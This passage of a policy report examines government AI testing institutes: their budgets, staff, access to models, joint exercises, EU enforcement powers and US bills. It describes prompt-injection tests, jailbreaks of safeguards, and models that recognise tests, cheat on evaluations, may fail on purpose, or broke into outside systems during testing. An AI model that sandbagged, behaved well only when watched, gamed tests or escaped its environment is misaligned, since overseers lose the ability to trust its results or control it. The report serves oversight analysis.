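The admission also made it easier for developers to dispute the institute's future findings, because they can now point to two faulty setups in four months. Anthropic had already paused some outside hacking tests in August, after the July incident. OpenAI had no reason to raise the errors in December, because the finding agreed with its own rating.

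Some readers will miss the institute's admission of the router fault. The introduction to its post on Zero Energy mentions the disabled safeguards but not the fault. The AFP report that Geo News carried mentions the missing defenders and safeguards but also omits the fault.

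## Other countries' institutes and the European Union's legal powers

The UK institute and the US centre belong to a network of ten government bodies that test AI, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. Together, the members have worked mostly on testing methods and much less on checking developers' claims. Separately, the EU's AI Office has had a legal right since August 2026 to demand information about a model and access to it.

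The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. It dropped "safety" from its name, as the UK institute and the US centre had done earlier that year.

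### Who runs the tests

The network has published reports on three joint exercises: a pilot in November 2024, tests of safety across languages and of hacking in February 2025, and tests of AI agents in July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists each member's part in the exercises, based on those reports.

| Member | Exercises with a recorded role | Exercises it helped lead | Exercises in which it ran models |
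|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 |

These figures are minimums, because the pilot report named only the three institutes that led it.

In the second exercise, Singapore tested two open-weight models in ten languages with over 6,000 translated prompts, and wrote the guide for marking the answers. Japan translated the prompts and ran some tests itself. France contributed hacking tasks it had developed. Australia, which made a separate agreement with the UK in May 2026, ran its own tests in Mandarin. In the third exercise, South Korea varied the setting that controls how random a model's output is, and found no significant effect on safety.

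Canada and Kenya translated tasks, marked answers and wrote analyses. Kenya also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them. An institute in this role can improve a test, but the reports do not show that it could check a figure reported by a developer on its own. Adan and colleagues could not tell whether Canada and Kenya had chosen this role.

The network publishes no list of members that test unreleased models. The pilot and the language tests used models that anyone could download, and the reports on the agent tests don't name their models. The published tests of unreleased models come from the UK and the US, which ran them under their own agreements with developers. Other members may do such work privately. The European Commission has negotiated some access. OpenAI gave it access to a new model in 2026, when the Commission still had no access to Claude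 Mythos Preview, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Anthropic also offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency.

### One model, three sets of scores

The pilot is the best evidence of how far institutes can disagree about the same model. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on public benchmarks, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published the results. The benchmarks included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, which tests reading comprehension and includes questions the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes something up. The F1 score for SQuAD2.0 combines precision P (the share of the model's answer that is right) and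 recall R (the share of the right answer that the model gives) as 2PR/(P + R).

| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, correct answers | 89.9%, later 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| SQuAD2.0, F1 score | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

In the mathematics test, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same examples, yet their first scores were more than six points apart. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the model's answers together, and traced the differences to how each team's software picked the final answer out of the text and to limits on how long the model could reason. After Singapore fixed its set-up, its score matched the US score.

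The institutes deliberately ran the reading test differently. The American institute told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The British and Singaporean institutes gave basic instructions, with no examples in the British version and four in the Singaporean one. The American score was more than nine points higher than the British one.

Most of the gaps between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its best rivals in the 2024 joint report were smaller than that. Those comparisons are more reliable than the pilot's scores, because each institute tested all the models in the same way. But a developer and an institute could easily report scores several points apart for the same model without either being dishonest. To show that a company had inflated a score, an institute would need the company's code and logs, or a gap too wide to result from differences in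 test set-up.

### Agents in nine languages

The US did not take part in the third exercise, which tested models as agents that use software tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks per language, covering fraud and leaks of private information. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others made a harmless request, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction.

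Human markers passed the larger model on about 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one on about 23%. These rates understate how safe the agents were, since a model also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't work the tools. Two other models marked the same behaviour and were usually more lenient. They disagreed with the human markers in 15–36% and 23–41% of cases, depending on the language, with the most disagreement in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Institutes often use a model to grade long answers, so their own results may have similar errors.

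The Canadian institute found that both models resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. It attributed this to the models' limited ability in Farsi, because they often failed to use the tools in that language and left harmful tasks incomplete. It expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

The UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran the hacking part, using two openly released models and 119 public capture-the-flag tasks. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, but Seah and colleagues warned that this might not hold for more capable models. In 2026 the UK institute found that newer models gain from larger budgets. One task gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Software faults turned up in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's, so the scores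 may be too low.

### What the members agreed in Seoul

In July 2026 the members met in Seoul, beside a large machine-learning conference. They had just completed their first joint guidance, International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is for outside evaluators, including private firms, who run existing tests that software can mark. It advises them to:

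- write down what they want to measure before they choose a test
- mark every model's answers in the same way, but allow different prompts if the aim is to find each model's best performance
- compare automatic marks with human ones on a sample
- record each change to the prompts and what it did to the scores
- avoid tests on which the best models all score near the maximum.

This would have prevented some of the confusion in the pilot. But the guidance doesn't cover attacks on safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do harm, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, or how to interpret results. It also leaves most of the detail on testing agents to other documents. The disputes over Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6.2 Astra were about those subjects, so the members have agreed on the easier part of the work. They plan to work on agents next.

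Individual members published papers on unresolved questions, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore's paper was about testing a whole product, not only the model inside it. France advised evaluators with little time or money to ask first which decision a test will inform, and to start with light tests. Canada argued that evaluators should be as open as possible and withhold only sensitive details, such as weapons data and jailbreak methods. A month earlier, the US centre, also a member, had reportedly been instructed to stop publishing.

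Nothing the network's members announced in Seoul gives one institute access to a model that another is testing. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute in September, the institute's membership of the network did not help it get access.

### What the EU AI Office can demand

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Companies with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce the risks those models pose. These duties began in 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until 2 August 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

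Since then the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has had five main powers, which WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists:

1. It can request information and documents.
2. It can obtain access to a model to evaluate it.
3. It can require a company to correct a problem or reduce a risk.
4. In serious cases it can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
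5. It can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU AI Office can evaluate a model only if the information it has requested is insufficient or a panel of scientists formally warns of a systemic risk, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. It can then appoint independent experts from the panel and request access to the model through the company's programming interface, or even to its source code. A company that refuses faces a fine.

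A separate document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, explains how companies can meet their duties. Signing it is optional, but companies that don't sign must meet those duties another way. Signatories must submit a safety and security report before they release a model, and the report should cover external evaluations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

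The Code calls for independent outside evaluation, but in June 2026 the Commission was still asking who should qualify. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop, planned for mid-July, on how independent and how skilled these evaluators should be. Without standards for both, a developer could pick a friendly or inexperienced firm and still report an outside evaluation.

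### How the office has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Borak (2026) reported for MLex that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received one. Most of the requests were probably about copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that only some developers of the most advanced models received questions about security.

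The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked developers how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, how they monitor the use of their models after release, and how they protect the models from theft. She did not name the companies.

In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received information requests about the summer's incidents, in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. These may have been among the requests sent in August. According to Bot Mutiny (*EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026), the AI Office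 had first reviewed the two companies' voluntary disclosures and found them insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

By early December there appeared to be no public report that the office had evaluated a model under its new powers, fined a company or restricted a product. So far it has used only the first power on the list. The unit that would carry out evaluations had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

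### A right in law and a voluntary agreement

Legal powers like the EU's would have changed some of the earlier cases. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, which the Code requires signatories to provide before release. British ministers could only say that they expected companies to keep their promises, whereas the AI Office can fine a company that doesn't answer its requests.

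The right would have helped less with Claude Mythos 5.1. The Act applies to models that companies place on the EU market, and Anthropic did not offer that model in Europe at launch, so the AI Office might have had no right to access it. A company that did have to give the EU access could also face a European fine if it followed a White House request to wait.

The EU's procedure is also slow. If a company ignores a request for information, the Commission issues another before it can impose a fine. The UK institute could test GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch because OpenAI agreed to it. An EU evaluation can start only after a request for information has failed, so it will usually come after release. It can still lead to a recall then, but it can't prevent misuse in the first weeks.

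The main objection to compelling companies to cooperate is that they may become less candid. Anything an engineer tells the AI Office could become evidence for a fine, so a prudent company would send its answers through lawyers and supply only what the request covers. The UK institute can't fine anyone, and in 2025 OpenAI's team worked with it on safeguards. A right to use a programming interface doesn't by itself produce that kind of help.

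The loss could affect the test results too. If a company is under investigation because its model may be dangerous, it benefits from a low score and has little reason to share techniques like the prompt that raised GLM-5.2's mathematics scores. The Act penalises incomplete or misleading answers to requests for information, but it would be hard to prove that a company had withheld a good prompt.

There is little evidence yet on whether this happens. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, described the supervision before August as "very cooperative" and the August requests as a sign that the office now expects companies to be prepared. The office seems to be aware of the danger. According to WSGR Data Advisor, it prefers what it calls technical compliance dialogues and uses its formal powers when those don't resolve its concerns. Virkkunen said that some developers received no security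 questions in August because they had already been in close contact with the Commission.

But voluntary disclosure has not been reliably candid either. The AI Office found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary documents insufficient after serious incidents, when candour matters most. The companies that were open with the UK institute in 2025 had chosen to take part, and a voluntary scheme gets no information from companies that don't.

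One way to reduce the conflict is to separate the people who test from the people who punish. In American aviation, NASA collects confidential safety reports from pilots, because pilots would be less willing to admit mistakes to the regulator that issues their licences. The EU has put both jobs in one office. Companies trust the UK institute because it has no power to punish them, but if a company stops cooperating, no regulator with a right to access the model can step in.

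## Money, staff, time and dependence on developers

A legal right to test a model, such as the one the EU AI Office has held since August, is of little use without the staff and computing to carry out tests. The UK institute and the US centre have more testing experience than the AI Office, but their resources are very unequal, and both rely on the companies they check for much of what a test requires.

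### Two budgets

Congress gave the US centre $10 million for fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. NIST, its parent agency, received $1.85 billion that year, including $55 million for AI work, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for fuller funding.

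The UK institute gets £240 million from the 2025 Spending Review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The money is part of a £2 billion AI settlement that, according to Highways Magazine, runs from 2026–27 to 2029–30, so the institute has about £60 million a year.

| | US centre | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Regular funding | $10 million a year | About £60 million ($80 million) a year |
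| Additional money | $10 million loan, spread over two years | £120 million, announced in October 2026 |
| Staff | Less than a third of the UK number | Over 100 technical staff |
| Leadership | Acting director since July 2026 | Two directors |

Published comparisons differ in which US money they count. ABC News put the US allocation at about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer also counted half of the loan, which comes from a federal fund for modernizing government technology, and found that the UK institute had almost six times as much. The gap will probably widen. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the extra £120 million without saying what period it covers. If spread over the same four years, it would raise the institute's funding to £90 million a year, about 12 times the American allocation.

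Transformer also noted that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 list several weaknesses that the UK institute found but none that the US centre found. The centre may have reported some privately, so the comparison is only a rough measure of the difference in output.

### What one evaluation costs

The computing for a single test is fairly cheap. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* put the average cost of a run with a 50-million-token limit at about $10, and the maximum at under $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 78 capture-the-flag tasks would cost about $4,000 per model. Based on the median cost per run, GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs on the Zero Energy range cost about $2,000 in total.

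People cost much more. Specialists spent five months on the Zero Energy range. If ten of them had worked on it full time at $250,000 a year each (both figures are invented), it would have cost about $1 million, a tenth of what the US centre gets in a year. The institute now has to pay for a harder range, because the models beat this one the first time they were tested on it, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*.

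New models also arrive quickly. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, thezvi noted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 had already come with very similar system cards. Counting same-day releases as one launch, Anthropic and OpenAI together had at least 12 launches between April and November, a rate of 18 a year. If each institute spent its whole allocation on those two companies, the US centre would have about $550,000 per launch and the UK institute about $4.5 million, with nothing left for Google, xAI, Meta, Chinese models or research.

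Computing could become a serious expense too. The institute estimates that an AI agent uses millions of tokens on tasks a person could finish in an hour, and will use billions on week-long tasks. At the price Anthropic quoted its partners for Mythos Preview, a billion tokens would cost at least $25,000 before discounts. Testing one model on ten such tasks, with ten attempts at each, would cost $2.5 million, a quarter of the American allocation.

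The proposed American remedy, H.R. 9363, would write the centre into law and authorize $20 million a year. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, which would give it about as much per launch as the UK institute has. He proposed that figure but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need, according to FedScoop. Transformer attributes the lower figure to House rules, which cap the amount such a bill can authorize, in this case at $20 million. Even if the bill passes, Congress would have to appropriate the money separately.

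### Directors and recruits

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of the US centre. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). A letter published by the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) cited press reports that the White House had forced out both men.

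Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST only three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but ABC News reported in November that the post was still vacant. It also reported that staff had left, without saying how many, as the White House was moving to supervise the centre directly.

It is hard to tell how much the vacancy has harmed testing. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that its work on frontier models had continued, and it published two assessments of Chinese models in July. The vacancy probably matters more when someone has to defend a finding. During the Fable 5 dispute, Fall was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities, but according to Transformer the centre's evaluations had little influence on the decision. An acting head who also runs a $1.85 billion agency has even less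 time to press the centre's case. Writing the centre into law would make it harder to abolish, but a president could still change its director.

The UK institute has changed leaders too. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became interim director in September 2025. By November 2026 the institute had two directors, who signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

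Both governments struggle to hire testers because companies pay more. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the House science committee in July that the centre needed money to bring in talented people for "tours of duty". The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) also blamed slow federal hiring, and recommended higher salaries and a reserve of experts who could serve without interrupting their private careers.

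Both institutes already recruit from the companies. Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI, is the US centre's head of AI safety. The UK institute says its technical staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These recruits know how to get the best performance from a model and which internal records to ask for. They may also own shares in a company they test or hope to return to it, and either would give them a reason to be lenient.

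A tester's past employer can also count against them. Transformer attributed Burns's removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Other Anthropic researchers might now hesitate to join the centre, which would deprive it of people who know one of the leading companies well.

Governments can make recruits sell their shares, keep them away from their former employer's models and require a delay before they return to industry. Each rule would deter some candidates, and the second could exclude the only one or two people on a small team who know a given company's systems. A reserve of current company employees would be quicker to set up, but they would have the strongest conflict of interest.

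### How long testers have

The dates are public in only some of the cases:

| Test | Tester | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025 | UK institute | Months, starting in May |
| Claude Fable 5's launch safeguards | UK institute | A few hours to a first result, then about two more days |
| Claude Fable 5's revised safeguards | US centre | 18 days at most, between the order of 12 June and its withdrawal |
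| Kimi K3 | Both | Seven days at most, from online launch to published report |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | UK institute | Four days, 10–13 November |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Mythos 5.1 | UK institute | None before release |
| Covered frontier models under the US order | US agencies | Up to 30 days |

In 2024 both institutes wrote only that their access was limited. The UK institute gave no number of days for Mythos Preview. Transformer reported that the US centre seems to have tested Fable 5 days before it went offline, so the testing could have happened shortly before or after its launch.

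The UK institute's 2024 plan allowed for several weeks of expert probing when a model made a large jump in ability. In November 2026 it had four days with a model that then beat the institute's hardest range. It could work that quickly because the range was ready and the agents needed little help. At the median time of 15.4 hours, the 12 runs would have taken about 185 hours one after another, nearly twice the hours in four days. The testers must therefore have run several at once.

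Human work is harder to speed up with more computers. If the UK testers who attacked Fable 5's safeguards had stopped after the first afternoon, they would have found no jailbreak for longer tasks, and even an honest report would have made the safeguards look stronger. Nobody knows what they would have found with two more weeks.

A guaranteed minimum period would help, but it would take up testers' time and delay releases. Thirty days for each of the 18 launches a year by Anthropic and OpenAI comes to 540 days of review, so the testers would have one or two reviews under way at all times for those two companies alone. The companies would lose up to a month of sales on each model, and defenders would wait longer for better tools. Testing throughout development, as the UK institute did with OpenAI in 2025, avoids this delay, but the testers may study a different version from the one customers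 get, as happened with o1.

### How a small computing budget hides ability

AISI found that success on its hacking tasks rises by about the same amount each time the token budget doubles. As an illustration, it described a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and might solve 30% with 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. For a budget of B million tokens:

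success rate ≈ 5% + 5.4 × log₂(B / 2)

| Tokens per attempt | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% |
| 10 million | about 18% |
| 50 million | 30% |
| 100 million | about 35% |

Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves a quarter of the tasks. A competent tester who stops at 10 million tokens would report that the model falls short of that threshold, while another competent tester who continues to 50 million would report that the same model reaches it. The formula can't hold indefinitely, since no model can solve more than 100% of the tasks, but if the score is still rising when the test stops, it understates what the model can do.

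AISI's test results also depend on how many tokens it lets a model use. According to its *More compute, more capability*, the best models with a budget of 2.5 million tokens could complete hacking tasks that take a human about two hours 80% of the time. With 50 million tokens, they could do the same for tasks that take 14 hours. No model finished the test The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester with a limit of 10 million would have recorded every model, including Mythos Preview, as failing.

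The budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. With 50 million tokens, the trend for models from the past year was about 60% steeper than with 2.5 million. If the institute's earlier estimate that task length doubles every 4.7 months were adjusted by the same amount, the doubling time would be roughly three months. In April, ministers told businesses that the doubling time was four months, which exaggerated the pace the institute had estimated but may still have understated the actual pace.

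Extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget.

AISI recommends publishing the full curve of performance against computing budget instead of one score, and it now tests frontier models at several budgets. It is also trying to find the smallest budget that gives an informative result and to predict the results of large runs from small ones. For hard tasks, each further gain in measured ability requires about twice as much computing as the one before, so more accurate tests cost more. Prediction would save money, but the institute would have to check its forecasts against some full-length runs, and a company could dispute a forecast more easily than a completed attack.

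### What developers contribute

A company with a closed model can contribute almost everything in a test except the questions:

- The model itself, at a time and in a version that the company chooses.
- Versions without safeguards. The UK institute could not have learned what GPT-6.2 Astra can do on Zero Energy if OpenAI's hacking safeguards had stayed on.
- Computing. For Kimi K3, the hosting arrangements limited the institutes to a selection of tests.
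- Staff who explain the system and repair it during the tests.
- Confidentiality terms, which protect the company's secrets and, if the institute gets the promises it asks for, keep the company from recording the test questions.

In June 2026, as the US government lifted its controls on Fable 5, Anthropic offered the government more access and resources. For models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, it promised earlier access to the models and their safeguards before broad release. It also promised technical staff to work beside the government's evaluators, a significant allocation of computing, new safeguards to test, and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks.

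The offer would relieve several of the US centre's shortages. But Anthropic did not specify a number of days or an amount of computing. It did not say who decides whether a model advances the frontier, and it made no commitment about publishing the results. It could also reduce its help later. After the UK institute's agents attacked real people and organisations in July, Anthropic paused some outside hacking tests. That was a reasonable precaution, but it also showed that a company can suspend testing of its own model.

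A tester who relies on such help may start to avoid conflict with the company. There is little sign of this in the public record. The UK institute reported its progress against Fable 5's safeguards, and the 2024 reports described jailbreaks bluntly. But self-censorship would be hard to see from outside, because it would mostly consist of skipping tests and leaving things out of reports.

Companies may have their own reasons to want a strong government tester. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the US centre more money and support, according to ABC News. A competent government test can reassure customers, and companies may prefer a voluntary institute to a regulator. Anthropic went further and wrote that the rules should become "strong regulation", applied equally to all frontier developers. That would make voluntary cooperation mandatory, and could weaken the informal cooperation that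 made the safeguard tests of 2025 so productive.

Governments could also buy their own computing. That would be enough for testing open-weight models, but developers would be reluctant to let a closed model's weights leave their own systems, because anyone who stole them could run the model without safeguards. Some American lawmakers have considered moving the centre to another department, such as Energy, which has supercomputing agreements with AI companies. Those agreements would give the centre more computing, but it would still depend on developers.

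The British government is also becoming more dependent on developers in other areas. OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million in model credits to a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from the AI Security Institute. The Treasury has announced £100 million of public money for the lab. The government will be accepting large gifts from two companies whose claims its institute checks.

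### Models that recognise a test

Even a well-funded institute with months of access could get a misleading result if the model detects that it is being tested. In the April 2026 experiment, an agent inside a sealed environment identified the UK institute by name, which is direct evidence that models can detect testing. Such a model could behave well during a safety test and differently with customers.

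This matters most for tests of behaviour. A model can't fake the ability to take over a simulated network, but it can hide that ability by failing on purpose, and it can choose to behave well during a test. eWeek reported that Anthropic saw severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5. The drop could mean that the newer model is safer or that it is better at noticing a simulation. Anthropic cautioned that the test does not predict behaviour in the real world.

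Cheating on a test is different from deliberately failing it, though people easily confuse the two. In July the AI Security Institute reported finding cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. A model that takes a shortcut to the answer may not detect that it is being tested. Cheating can raise a model's score and overstate its ability, while deliberate failure lowers the score and makes a dangerous model look harmless.

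The natural remedy is a more realistic test, but that can be dangerous. Open internet access let the UK institute's agents reach real people in July. The December range had no internet access, which was safer but gave a suspicious model one more clue that it was being tested. Testers could instead build convincing imitations of the internet, but that would take more months of specialists' time.

Testers might also be able to detect when a model believes it is being tested by using a probe of its internal activity. Anthropic already uses a similar probe to screen Fable 5's traffic. Testers would have to check their probe carefully before relying on it. For closed models, the institute would also need deeper access than an ordinary customer has, which only the developer can give.

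## Whether legislators believe developers more when an institute has tested

However much money, time and access an institute has, its tests help lawmaking only if legislators take notice of them. In 2026 members of Congress and Parliament cited institutes' findings and drafted laws about testing, but there is much less evidence that the tests made them trust developers more. Trusting a developer more because an institute has checked its claims is a bigger step than citing a finding in a letter, and it happens in private and leaves little trace. Legislators can also pass laws that strengthen an institute, bypass it or ignore it.

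### Letters from Congress

American legislators put their doubts in writing in the summer of 2026, after the order against Claude Fable 5, the halt to the US centre's reports and several incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems.

| Date | Author | Addressed to | Main evidence | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Senator Ted Budd (Republican) | Two White House officials | The centre's reports on DeepSeek | Let the centre publish |
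| 3 August | Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democrats | Six senior officials | The Fable 5 order | Public rules, set in statute |
| 5 August | Senator Jim Banks (Republican) | The Treasury Secretary | OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents | Attention to unreleased models |
| 10 August and 2 September | Representative Greg Casar (Democrat) | OpenAI and Anthropic | The same incidents | Logs and fuller answers |
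| 13 August | Representative Ro Khanna (Democrat) | The Commerce Secretary | The joint test of Kimi K3 | Reasons for the centre's troubles |

Budd argued that open results help outside researchers as well as the government, and that the centre could work alongside the NSA. He called its experts a trusted resource for America's top AI companies, but he did not claim that its work had given Congress more reason to trust those companies. He praised the centre's DeepSeek reports for helping businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

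Khanna made the most direct use of a finding. In the letter, which Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP published, he quoted the institutes' sentence about Kimi K3's safeguards failing to prevent attempted attacks and asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick how he would respond. Lutnick could hardly dismiss the sentence, since his own department's centre had helped write it. Khanna also asked why officials had blocked the centre from publishing.

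Both men cited findings about Chinese models, partly because the centre has published so little on American ones. But members of Congress could also have quoted the UK institute, which publishes results on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Gillibrand's group mentioned neither the UK institute's account of its attack on Fable 5's safeguards, which was in Anthropic's system card, nor the US centre's verdict, which Anthropic had reported five weeks before the senators wrote.

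What worried them was the government's conduct. MeriTalk reported their complaint that an "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" would push customers towards Chinese models. As evidence, the senators wrote that the share price of one Chinese laboratory had roughly doubled after the Fable 5 order. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, on questions that included:

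- how officials decide that a model is dangerous enough to restrict
- how they tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable ability
- whether independent experts can take part in the government's benchmarking, and under what legal authority
- how a company can present technical evidence or appeal.

The question about independent experts resembles the Federation of American Scientists' proposal for outside assessors, published two months later. The senators concluded that rigorous evaluation of frontier models ultimately needs a statute.

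Testing just before release is early enough for most products, which can do little harm before they go on sale, but an AI model can do harm while its developer is still testing it. Sen. Jim Banks raised this problem in *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026), pointing out that only OpenAI's own staff used the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face. An internal research model was also involved in Anthropic's incidents. Banks asked whether an "oversight structure" such as a "FINRA for AI" would cover such models. FINRA is the private body that supervises American stockbrokers. He also asked for a staff briefing within 60 days.

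Rep. Greg Casar's exchange with OpenAI and Anthropic shows how some legislators treat a developer's account that no government body has checked. On 10 August he and dozens of colleagues asked the companies for information about their incidents. Both replied, and *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) calls the replies insufficient. Neither company had released the logs he wanted. According to Casar, Anthropic had not said how many times in the past year a model it used internally had acted outside its permitted environment, or whether it had told any government body.

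Casar's letters show that a company's willingness to answer questions wasn't enough for him, and that he wanted raw records he could have someone check. Comparing them with the letters that cite the institutes doesn't show that legislators believe claims only when a public tester has checked them. An accident raises more suspicion than a launch announcement does, and politicians who write to a company after a break-in rarely say they are satisfied with the first reply.

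### What the bills would do

The House science committee's unanimous vote for H.R. 9363, which would establish the US centre in law, is the clearest sign that American legislators value the centre. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, tried to remove a limit on hiring specialists but withdrew the attempt because nobody knew the right number. The text prepared for the vote, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), allows 15 such specialists, at salaries up to the Vice President's.

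The bill would do less to make test results public or useful to regulators:

- Developers would join through voluntary agreements.
- The director could publish an evaluation but would not have to.
- Information that a company provides would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the centre could release it only with the company's consent.
- No federal, state, local or tribal government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities.
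- The centre would have no power to make or enforce rules.

If a test result counts as information the company provided because the company supplied the model, the company could veto publication. Otherwise, the director decides. The bill requires an annual report to two congressional committees on matters such as the budget, foreign competition and new abilities, but not on how particular models performed. It would therefore secure the centre's existence without guaranteeing that Congress learns what the centre finds.

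One clause would let the director share information and collaborate with similar institutes abroad, except in hostile countries. That would give the centre clear authority to work with the UK institute, but the White House could still ask companies to test in America first.

The FRONTIER Act, a second bill by Obernolte, written with the Democrat Lori Trahan, would rely on private auditors. It would apply to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, according to its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Developers with revenue above $50 million that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion would also have to retain an "independent verification organization", which would need a government licence and could see the company's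 unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to report it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90. A company could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and Congress would receive every order. These procedures address some of the complaints in the Gillibrand letter. They would also give test results a clear legal use, because officials defending an order would need evidence that a judge could examine.

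The summary doesn't mention the US centre. In June, a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act had assigned the centre to certify the private verifiers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The FRONTIER Act would instead have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security license them, and the Under Secretary might well use the centre's staff but would not have to. So the sponsors would make companies hire outside verifiers rather than rely mainly on government testing to settle doubts about developers. Congress's audit office would report each year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry.

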